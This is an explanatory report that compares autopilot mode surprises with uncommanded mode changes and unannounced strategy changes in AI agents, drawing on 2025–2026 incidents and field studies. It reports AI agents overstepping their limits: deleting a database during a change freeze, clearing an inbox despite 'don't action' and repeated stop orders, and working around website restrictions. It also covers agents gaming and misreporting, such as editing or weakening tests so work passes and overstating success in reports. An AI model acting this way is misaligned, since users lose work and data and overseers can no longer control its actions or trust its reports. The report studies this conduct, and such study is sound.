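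The best evidence from real operations comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which observers ride in the cockpit on a random sample of an airline's flights. PARC/CAST analysed the observers' written accounts and found that pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation, both in take-off and climb and in descent and landing. Some crews still became confused about modes when they had announced and cross-checked them correctly. The crews that avoided confusion knew more than the procedures demanded, briefed each other more fully, and anticipated what a mode would do.

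This finding deserves more weight than the accident statistics because the flights were not chosen for having gone wrong. But it doesn't prove that briefing prevents confusion, since crews who understand the automation well are likely to brief it better and to make fewer mistakes anyway. An airline could test whether briefing helps by training some of its crews to brief expected mode changes and comparing them with the rest.

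Several airlines also told PARC/CAST that they had overdone it. Their pilots had become so occupied with mode names that they risked neglecting the flight path. The crew at Bangalore had an extreme form of this problem, correctly identifying open descent but then overlooking their airspeed.

### Training

PARC/CAST cites a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots around the world. In their first six months on their current aircraft, 61 per cent repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system (FMS). Only 25 per cent said that their training had prepared them adequately, and 62 per cent needed three to twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with the system. The pilots asked for more practice with automation surprises and with changing between modes.

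These answers show a demand for training, but they don't show how much improved training would help. In *Recommendation 15-11*, the advisory committee asked the FAA for guidance on teaching modes. It later recommended simulator sessions in which the mode changes unexpectedly and pilots practise getting back to the one they want. This practice could address inert knowledge, since pilots would have to use a rule as well as recite it.

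PARC/CAST doubted that training would be enough on its own. FMS errors occurred in every age group and culture, and training had been unable to eliminate them. The group nevertheless relied on training for the near term, because many aircraft already in service would still be flying ten years later.

### Certification rules

The 1996 study also led to changes in the rules for new aircraft. In 2006, the FAA rewrote its standard for autopilots, autothrottles and flight directors (*Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*). The current text in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, requires designers to minimise crew errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. The system must also indicate its current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions. The position of a switch does not count as an indication, so the cruise control that surprised Degani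 would not have met this requirement. EASA proposed a matching European rule that also drew on the 1996 study.

Another paragraph of the same US rule requires protection against unsafe speeds, and the 737's speed reversion is one example. Regulators therefore require a function that can produce uncommanded mode changes, and separately require designers to make those changes visible. This compromise is reasonable because a stall is worse than an unexpected mode change, but it limits how far designers can eliminate uncommanded changes.

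Section 25.1302 is a broader rule that covers crew error across the whole flight deck. It requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, let the crew intervene, and help them manage their own errors as far as practicable. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that a design complies, and gives advice on controls, displays, system behaviour and error management. This responded to the 1996 team's recommendation that certification should test designs for the errors they might lead crews to make.

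The flight guidance rule came ten years after the study and applies to only part of the fleet, because it covers only new designs and significant changes to existing ones. When PARC/CAST reviewed the 1996 recommendations in 2013, it found that standardising the names, symbols and layout of modes "isn't really being addressed for transport airplanes". It also noted that accidents had become so rare that further safety rules were hard to justify on cost. The low accident rate also makes the rules hard to evaluate, because even a useful rule might prevent too few accidents for anyone to detect its effect.

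The official advice has changed little in the last few years. The FAA lists as active both its 2014 guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, and its 2022 circular for airlines, *Flightpath Management*. In the circular, which is not legally binding, the FAA adopts much of the advisory committee's advice on callouts. It asks airlines to train pilots to select, interpret and anticipate modes, and to make clear that pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times.

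Research that Mumaw and Sarter published in 2024 suggests that interfaces were still causing trouble years after the rules began requiring clear indications. It also suggests that airlines are teaching crews to monitor modes without an agreed account of how to do it well.

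## Do AI products have modes that change without a command?

Some chat services and AI agents have settings that work much like an autopilot's modes, and several of these settings can change without the user selecting a new one. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, towards a goal the user has set.

A coding agent may have a planning mode, in which it can read a project's files but not edit them, and an acting mode, in which it can do both. Its permission level determines what it may do without the user's approval. In a chat service, users can often choose which language model answers them, and the models differ in tone, ability and what they refuse to discuss.

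An agent also has a working memory, called its context, which holds the text the model uses to produce its next step, including the user's instructions. If an instruction such as "ask me first" is all that keeps an agent from acting, losing that instruction has the same effect as switching from a mode that suggests actions to one that takes them. The context is less obviously a mode, though, because nobody selects its contents from a menu.

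### From planning to acting

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user's post on the company's forum about a version from April 2026, describes a session in Plan mode, which is read-only. The agent had written a plan and asked about the scope of the work. When the user answered, the agent replied that the plan already covered this, announced that it was switching to agent mode to carry out the plan, and called the tool that changes the mode.

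That tool was supposed to require the user's consent, and it returned a message that the user had rejected the switch. But the next system message told the agent that it was now in agent mode and should continue. The user noticed and switched the agent back to Plan mode. According to the post's title, the agent had started to damage files, but according to its text, no files changed.

According to the user, the agent also had conflicting instructions, one to make no changes until explicitly told to and another to be proactive about switching to the best mode.

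This is one user's account, and the user declined to send the request number that would have let Cursor trace the session. But a staff member replied that the company was already tracking this class of bug and had seen several similar reports in the previous couple of weeks. The staff member attributed it to a race between the rejection and the mode change, in which the two updates could conflict depending on their timing. He or she gave no date for a fix, but advised users to turn off automatic mode switching and add "stay in plan mode" to their answers in the meantime.

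The closest cockpit case is a mode change that occurs as a side effect of an input, such as the altitude entry that could put an A320 into open descent. The autopilot applied a fixed rule that a pilot could in principle learn, whereas in Cursor a language model interpreted the answer, so the same words might have a different effect next time. But the agent announced the switch in a plain sentence, which is easier to notice than a few letters on an annunciator.

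### Permission levels

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three settings that together make up its permission level, according to a blog about the product (Vaughan, 2026). One limits what the agent can technically do, another sets when it must ask before acting, and the third sets whether the user or an automatic reviewer answers.

Choosing a model can change these settings. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), if the user selects a model that specialises in cybersecurity, Codex lets the agent write only in the project's own workspace and applies a stricter approval policy. These settings override the user's configuration, and the user cannot relax the approval policy below a minimum for that model.

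This is an indirect mode change, but it is fairly benign because it makes the agent ask more often. Codex also shows a notice when the automatic reviewer takes over, so the user is much like a pilot who knows about a hard envelope limit.

People seem to care whether an agent asks permission, separately from how well it does the job. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. For a task that involved emailing a professor, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 out of 5. They regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. All were computer science undergraduates with little experience of agents, and they might want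 fewer approvals as they got used to them.

### Which model answers

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. There was no transition period, and conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

OpenAI had selected the new model, so the cockpit equivalent is a captain who changes the mode while the first officer is busy. GPT-5 was also designed to switch between versions of itself according to the difficulty of the question. Information Age reported that Altman admitted this switcher had broken, but the failure was an ordinary fault in an intended feature.

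The following month, users found that ChatGPT was sending some of their messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and identifies the other model as gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. He said that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

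OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would reroute conversations showing acute distress. The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description was broader. Even a user who had read the announcement therefore could not have predicted every switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that users could not turn the router off and had no clear sign of when it rerouted a conversation.

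Forum posts show how some users experienced this. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes choosing GPT-4o and getting answers marked "GPT-5 used" mid-conversation, without knowing whether the model or the label was wrong. A commenter in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* triggered a switch with an imaginary scenario about company politics. These posts can't show how often rerouting happened, but Turley's statement confirms that it did.

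The router works like an aircraft's speed protection. When the conversation crosses a threshold, it replaces the user's choice of model with the designers' choice. OpenAI (2025) gave a reasonable case for this, writing that mental health experts had guided the changes, which were meant to help ChatGPT calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. That case supports the switch better than it supports the way OpenAI disclosed it. A pilot can read the mode off the annunciator at any moment, whereas a ChatGPT user had to suspect a change before thinking to ask.

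A similar dispute over Codex followed in February 2026. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reports that GPT-5.3-Codex became slower and felt different while they were working. They turned on the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI was using automatic classifiers to detect risky cybersecurity work and sending flagged requests to the less capable model. OpenAI's general policy states that it may do this, but users cannot tell from the policy when their own requests are being rerouted.

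Disclosure has improved since then. A forum user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a statement from OpenAI that it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April the product displayed a notice and the logs recorded the model. The classifier still made mistakes, and one user triggered it while tidying the interface of an ordinary program.

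In June 2026, an OpenAI help page described a message that warns Codex users of an extra safety check and lets them retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Users can therefore choose a switch that the earlier system made for them. The July version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes checks that can delay or withhold an answer and does not mention switching models. Both versions concern biology and cybersecurity, so they do not show whether OpenAI now tells people when it reroutes an emotional conversation. The argument over GPT-4o ended when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

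### Did the inbox agent lose its instruction?

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had begun clearing out her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. This workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

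Compaction keeps a session within the amount of text a language model can take in at once. When a session nears the limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, and the model continues from the summary.

Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands until she reached the computer and shut down its processes. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

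The evidence that compaction removed the instruction comes mostly from Yue's own account. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer seems to contradict her explanation, but the model could have produced it even if the original instruction was gone, because her question restated the rule.

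Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. The text of the summary would probably settle the question. According to The OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, but the published accounts rely on Yue's explanation.

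Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with a different inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. They let the session grow to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compacted it, and sent a message such as "Keep going." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In one, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

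| Did the summary keep the rule? | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| No | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Yes | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the second row is based on five summaries. The experiment also included no sessions that grew equally long without compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) partly fills that gap. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the full conversation was in view, but after ordinary compaction they broke the rule in 30 per cent of trials. To separate the effect of losing the rule from that of session length, Chen tested one model on an uncompressed conversation of about 5,900 tokens, and it never broke the rule. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that left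 the rule out, and never when the rule was put back. The inbox sessions were far longer than that conversation, so length may still have played some part in them.

The violation rate after compaction ranged from zero to 59 per cent across models and depended mainly on which model wrote the summary. It also depended on where the rule was. Compaction did not affect rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software leaves intact. Yue gave her rule in an ordinary message, the kind that compaction rewrites.

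Given this evidence, her explanation is probably correct. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. An agent can therefore break a rule that is still in its context. Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why Yue's agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

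The cockpit equivalent of the trigger would be a threshold that the system reaches during normal operation. The effect is closer to the cancelled altitude capture in Palmer's study, since a limit disappeared without the operator's knowledge. The A320 had the opposite problem, because it kept an old descent rate in memory.

OpenClaw can notify users when it compacts a session, but the Playbook describes this as a setting. A fix listed in the Openclaw Newsletter shows that the software could also skip the notice without recording the omission. Since August 2026, OpenClaw has marked where compaction changed the history. Like the 747-400's green box, the marker does not explain what the change means for the task. The same release lets users rewind a conversation, but this does not restore deleted files or recall sent messages.

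Keeping the rules out of the summary would be safer. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy lasting instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software added back after compaction. The list preserved more than 90 per cent of these instructions, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the ordinary methods they tested.

### Which cases count?

| Case | What the user could see | Who could reverse it | Classification |
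|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor leaves Plan mode | The agent's announcement | The user | Uncommanded mode change caused by a bug |
| Codex tightens its approval policy | A notice | The user, by choosing another model | Uncommanded mode change, disclosed |
| Old chats open in GPT-5 | The older models were gone | OpenAI | Change commanded by OpenAI, with poor notice |
| ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages | The model's name, if the user asked | OpenAI; the switch was temporary | Uncommanded mode change, poorly disclosed |
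| Codex reroutes flagged requests, February 2026 | The model's name in a log | OpenAI, sometimes after an identity check | Uncommanded mode change, poorly disclosed at first |
| OpenClaw loses "ask first" | At most, a notice of compaction | The user, by restating the rule or shutting the agent down | Probably an uncommanded mode change, plus a failure to stop |

The Cursor case belongs in two categories. The agent misread the answer and requested a mode change, but the session would have stayed in Plan mode if the software had honoured the rejection. With automatic switching turned on, a similar misreading could change the mode even when the software works as designed.

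Calling the OpenClaw case a mode change stretches the term, because "ask first" was an instruction in a conversation and the product had no such setting. The term seems justified if compaction removed the instruction, since the agent then worked under a different rule that nobody had chosen. If the instruction was still there, the agent disobeyed it, which is not a mode change.

Replit's coding agent is a clearer example of disobedience. In July 2025, it deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The incident is one of 695 reviewed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). By that account, the freeze was still in force and no mode had changed. A permission setting that blocked the agent from changing the database would have prevented the deletion, but a better summary would not have.

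## How often do AI agents change strategy without saying so?

An AI agent makes an unannounced strategy change when it switches from the agreed method, scope or goal to a different one without telling the user at the time. The Replit agent's deletion of a database is an example. Several large studies of agents at work appeared in 2026, but none counted exactly these changes, so any estimate has to come from related measurements.

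Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails a test. After two failed attempts, the agent edits the test so that it accepts the wrong answer. All the tests now pass, but the agent has switched from the user's goal of a working function to the easier goal of a passing test.

Similar requests can go wrong, or right, in other ways.

| What the agent did | What to call it |
|---|---|
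| Changed the function but introduced another bug | A mistake |
| Took "get the tests passing" to mean that it could edit the tests | A misread request |
| Gave up on the function and edited the test without telling the user | An unannounced strategy change |
| Did the same, then reported a repaired function although its own reasoning recorded that there was none | An unannounced strategy change, with signs of deception |
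| Told the user that the test looked wrong and asked whether to change it | An announced proposal |

Tests are sometimes wrong, so an agent can be right to edit one, but doing so without the user's knowledge is a problem. If the agent mentions the edit only in its closing summary, the change was still unannounced because the user couldn't object during the work, though the user can then undo it.

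A misreading and a change of strategy may leave identical edits, so it is often impossible to tell them apart from a log of the agent's actions. A charge of deception also needs some evidence that the agent had the accurate version available. The reasoning text that a model writes as it works sometimes provides this evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that was asked to update a set of tests. It removed a failing test, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user in a summary that the tests had been converted.

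An agent can edit a test just to finish a task, without any aim of its own that conflicts with the user's instructions. Deliberate deception can go much further. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which models pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model, and in which an agent might alter records or hide a code change.

Researchers can also look for a switched goal without judging intent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written specification, visible tests that check its features separately, and hidden tests that combine them. An agent that has passed the visible tests without doing what the user wanted is likely to fail the hidden ones. Those failures can expose the switched goal, but they don't show whether the agent told anyone about it.

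### Sessions in which the user objected

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or intended, and the developer corrected it or objected. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93 per cent.

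The published percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the largest share of sessions that could contain each kind of episode. The actual share is lower if any session had more than one episode of the same kind.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Approximate number | Highest possible share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
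| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 6,180 | 30% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 4,340 | 21% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | 3,640 | 18% |
| It went beyond the scope of the request | 10.20% | 1,640 | 8% |

The categories overlap, so their shares total about 130 per cent when the three that the table leaves out (faulty code, wrong diagnoses and badly formed commands) are included.

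None of the categories matches an unannounced strategy change. Some agents broke a constraint by asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, which is the opposite of acting without notice. Going beyond scope seems closer, since it typically involved an agent taking a question as permission to edit code or turning a narrow task into a larger redesign. But in 39 per cent of these episodes the agent had also misread the request, so it may have been carrying out the request as it had interpreted it.

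The episodes that best match an unannounced change of strategy are probably those in which the agent both broke a constraint and misreported its work. Typically, it reported that it had met a condition when it had not. These episodes make up 27.56 per cent of the misreporting episodes. There are about 1,000 of them, or 6 per cent of all episodes, in at most 5 per cent of sessions. They must include some oversights, in which the agent missed a requirement and never chose a different course.

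Tang and colleagues do not give the share of sessions with at least one episode of any kind, but two of their other figures allow an estimate. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project had one 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent after a session without one. If the overall share p is steady, then

p = 0.519p + 0.336(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.41. So developers visibly objected to something in roughly two sessions out of five.

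The study counts an episode only when the developer objects, which is a serious limitation here. It misses cases where an agent edits the test and the developer never looks, or notices and quietly reverses the change. The study is therefore better at finding open disobedience than hidden changes, and the pilot surveys have the same weakness.

The study included only episodes in which someone objected, so it would mostly miss agents that caught their own errors early. This affects its findings on how problems were resolved. Where the log showed a resolution, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3 per cent of cases, and 91 per cent took explicit pushback.

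In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the harm was limited to the developer's lost time and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation.

### Are agents getting better?

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by about 0.00026 a day, or roughly 0.12 over the fifteen months. That is a steep fall compared with the averages of 0.13 episodes per message in code editors and 0.05 in command-line tools. Some of it may reflect a change in the sample, since the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months.

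Over the same period, broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up less. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code, which is easy to test, more than obedience and honest reporting, which are harder to measure. This is plausible, but the total fell so steeply that constraint violations per message have probably become rarer too, even though their share grew.

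The evidence for a rise in misreporting is also weaker than the evidence for a rise in broken constraints. The rise in misreporting is statistically significant across all sessions, but not for editors or command-line tools separately, whereas the rise in broken constraints is significant for both.

Command-line agents usually work for longer between messages, and broken constraints accounted for 49 per cent of their episodes, compared with 32 per cent for agents in editors. When command-line agents did damage, they more often affected something beyond the code, such as a live website. If developers are moving towards longer tasks with less supervision, the remaining failures will be harder to catch.

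### What users could not see or stop

Incident databases contain more serious cases. Wang and colleagues took 695 incidents from two public collections and sorted them into 12 categories of failure in the interaction between a person and an agent. An incident can fall into several categories. These six relate to hidden changes.

| Failure | Incidents | Of these, with a highly autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
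| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected something else | 152 | 38 |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The user could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The user tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| The user could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |

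Only 38 of the 695 incidents involved poor visibility, but this is weak evidence that visibility is usually good. An incident enters a database because somebody found out about it, and an action nobody can see is unlikely to produce a news story. Many of the incidents also have little to do with a change of strategy. About two-thirds involved systems with low autonomy, including chatbots and voice assistants.

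Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what the public record contains, not how often failures happen in use. They also checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the review. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 incidents in total.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Someone asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. A Cursor agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, so even if it had sent a message at that moment, nobody could have read it and acted in time.

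In the Replit deletion, the agent acted against instructions as well as without notice. The founder using it had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. Afterwards the agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

That message was candid, but the founder learned of the deletion only once it was complete, so the case is a good example of an unannounced change rather than of an agent hiding what it did. The agent also doesn't seem to have misread the request, since a freeze on all changes is hard to misinterpret. But a confession written afterward, like the OpenClaw agent's answer to Summer Yue, is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

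Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified.

These were mainly changes of method, in which Claude kept its assigned goal but pursued it in a way the restriction was meant to prevent. A person doing the same job would be expected to stop and ask, or at least mention the obstacle. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

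Anthropic has better access to its models' logs than any outsider, so it can find events that no user would report. But it published the cases only as examples, so they don't show how often agents change strategy without saying so.

### Do agents' reports match what they did?

A user who leaves an agent to work alone usually learns what happened from its final report. If that report were complete and accurate, the user would at least learn of an unannounced change at the end.

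*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of each agent session: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its closing report. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. On average, agents left 27.7 per cent of their planned steps undone, and their reports covered about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

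A report has to omit some actions, because listing every one would make it as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. An omission matters when the user would have wanted to know about the action, but these figures do not distinguish between failing to mention an opened file and failing to mention a deleted test.

Nor do abandoned steps amount to changes of strategy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far an agent had departed from its plan:

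divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps).

The agent that was supposed to repair a function planned to read the code, edit the function and run the tests. In the log, it edited the test instead of the function. The divergence is still zero, because both edits count as writing. An agent that planned to read three files but found what it needed in the first and stopped there would have a much higher divergence.

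They also asked whether reports drift back towards the original plan. Their index is the proportion of reported steps that match the plan minus the proportion that match the log. Suppose an agent planned to read, write and run, but only read and ran, then reported that it had written and run. Both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median across all sessions was zero, but the index rose with divergence, with a correlation of about 0.55.

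The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of it follows from how the index is calculated. When the log contains the whole plan in order, the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log, so the index is never above zero. Agents that followed their plans were therefore bound to look accurate on this measure. The study still gives good reason not to rely on a report as a record of what an agent did, whatever the direction of the report's errors.

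Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined accuracy more directly in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions and checked the claims in one report from each against the log, whether or not the user had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. One researcher checked the claims and another verified the checks.

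The researchers examined what the false claims were about in a separate set of 339, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. In only 13 claims, or about 4 per cent, had the agent misstated which actions it had taken or when.

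So agents seldom seem to invent a false history of their actions, but they can still leave a change of strategy out of a report in which every sentence is true. For example, the agent that edited the test can truthfully report that all the tests pass. The Transluce team, which published Zhang's study, also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, since confirming an omission means checking the whole session.

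Transluce used a language model to judge whether agents had oversold their work in about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff. An agent oversold its work if it would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture when it could easily have given an accurate one. Agents did this in 34.7 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7 per cent of Transluce's own. Severe cases, in which the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences serious, made up 1.8 and 0.1 per cent respectively.

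The same study counted sessions in which an agent weakened a test, review or other check on its work without permission, which is closer to a change of strategy. Transluce found this in 14.7 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, including severe cases in 1.9 per cent, but in only 0.7 per cent of its own sessions, none of them severe. One developer, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases. The rate depends heavily on how many rules users set, because an agent can only break rules that a project has.

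In some of these sessions, the agent's reasoning showed the decision to change strategy as it happened. One user had explicitly invoked a workflow with several review steps. The agent first reasoned that it should follow the workflow, then decided that the fix was too small to need it and skipped it. A user reading that text at the time could have stepped in, but only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, usually a short fragment. Earlier research has also found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, so reasoning text that mentions no change of strategy does not prove that the agent kept to the agreed one.

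### Results from controlled tests

Smaller tests suggest that agents are much more reliable when they admit failure than when they report success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents, and the researchers compared their final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In several cases, an agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form.

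*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested a situation similar to the example of the edited test. It gave 14 combinations of model and software small projects that each had a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished. In 12 attempts each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. This is a better result than the field studies might suggest. But 12 attempts are very few, and an agent that cheated 20 per cent of the time would still have about a 7 per cent chance of not cheating in any of them.

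Rates from tests may not carry over to ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose made its performance worse. A test can therefore exaggerate a problem if the model misjudges the test's purpose.

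### What rate can be defended?

No study supports a figure for how often agents change strategy without saying so. The most defensible figure covers a broader problem. In SWE-chat, about a third of agents' reports or sessions contained at least one false, unsupported or misleading claim about the work. Yang and colleagues identified these claims by hand and Transluce used a model as judge, and their results are only a few points apart.

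Both teams drew on the same collection of sessions, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the methods give consistent results than that the rate holds for agents in general. The sessions date from the first four months of 2026 and come mostly from a few Claude models that newer ones have since replaced. In Transluce's own sessions, the rate was about a sixth as high under the same definition and judge. So although a third is a reasonable estimate for that collection, it is a poor estimate of the rate any particular user would see.

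Much lower figures can also be correct, because they measure different things. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety findings for its Mythos Preview model, reports circumvented restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a session may contain dozens. If each session contained 60 completions, a rate just under 0.01 per cent would mean the behaviour could still occur in up to about 0.6 per cent of sessions.

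In at most 5 per cent of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' data, a developer objected to an agent that had both broken a constraint and misreported its work. This gives a rough sense of how often agents change strategy without saying so. The true rate could be higher, because the data omit changes that developers missed, or lower, because many of those episodes were probably oversights rather than changes of strategy.

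A direct measurement would start with a random sample of sessions and a written record of what each user and agent had agreed. Reviewers would mark every departure from that agreement in the log and check whether the agent told the user before the next step that was hard to undo. They would also have to judge which departures mattered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that developers were no more likely to rewrite an agent's code when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so a simple count would probably include mostly harmless changes, as counts of unobserved mode changes in cockpits do.

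## Which aviation lessons hold for AI agents?

There is no firm estimate of how often AI agents change strategy unannounced, but the known cases look enough like mode surprises that aviation's remedies are worth trying. Some of those remedies depend on cockpit features that agents lack.

An autopilot has a finite list of modes. The Boeing 747-400's autopilot has 21, and an engineer can write down what each one does and what ends it. An AI agent also has a finite list of permission settings, but not of strategies, because it can combine its tools in ways that nobody has listed or tested.

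The flight mode annunciator takes the mode it displays from the same logic that flies the aircraft, so a pilot who reads VNAV ALT can be almost certain that the aircraft is in that mode. An agent's report is text generated by a language model, and it can be wrong about what the agent did. Pilots also hold licences and train on each type of aircraft they fly, whereas most people who use agents have not been trained to supervise them.

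An agent has an advantage over an aeroplane, which has to keep flying while its crew work out what has gone wrong. The agent can usually stop and wait, and its user can often restore the earlier version of a file, although nobody can unsend an email or recover a database whose backups have gone.

### Announce changes when they happen

This lesson carries over almost unchanged, since a user who learns of a change before the next irreversible step can still object. Pochampally and colleagues found that people wanted to know even when little was at stake. When OpenClaw planned a schedule for the students in their study, it also saved the schedule as a file, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this had surprised them. The schedule was useful, but it bothered them that OpenClaw hadn't mentioned the file.

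Getting the user to see the announcement is harder. Pilots sit in front of the annunciator, but developers may not be watching their agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that they rarely watched an agent work, tending instead to give it a small task and review the result. A participant in another interview study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), complained that following an agent closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

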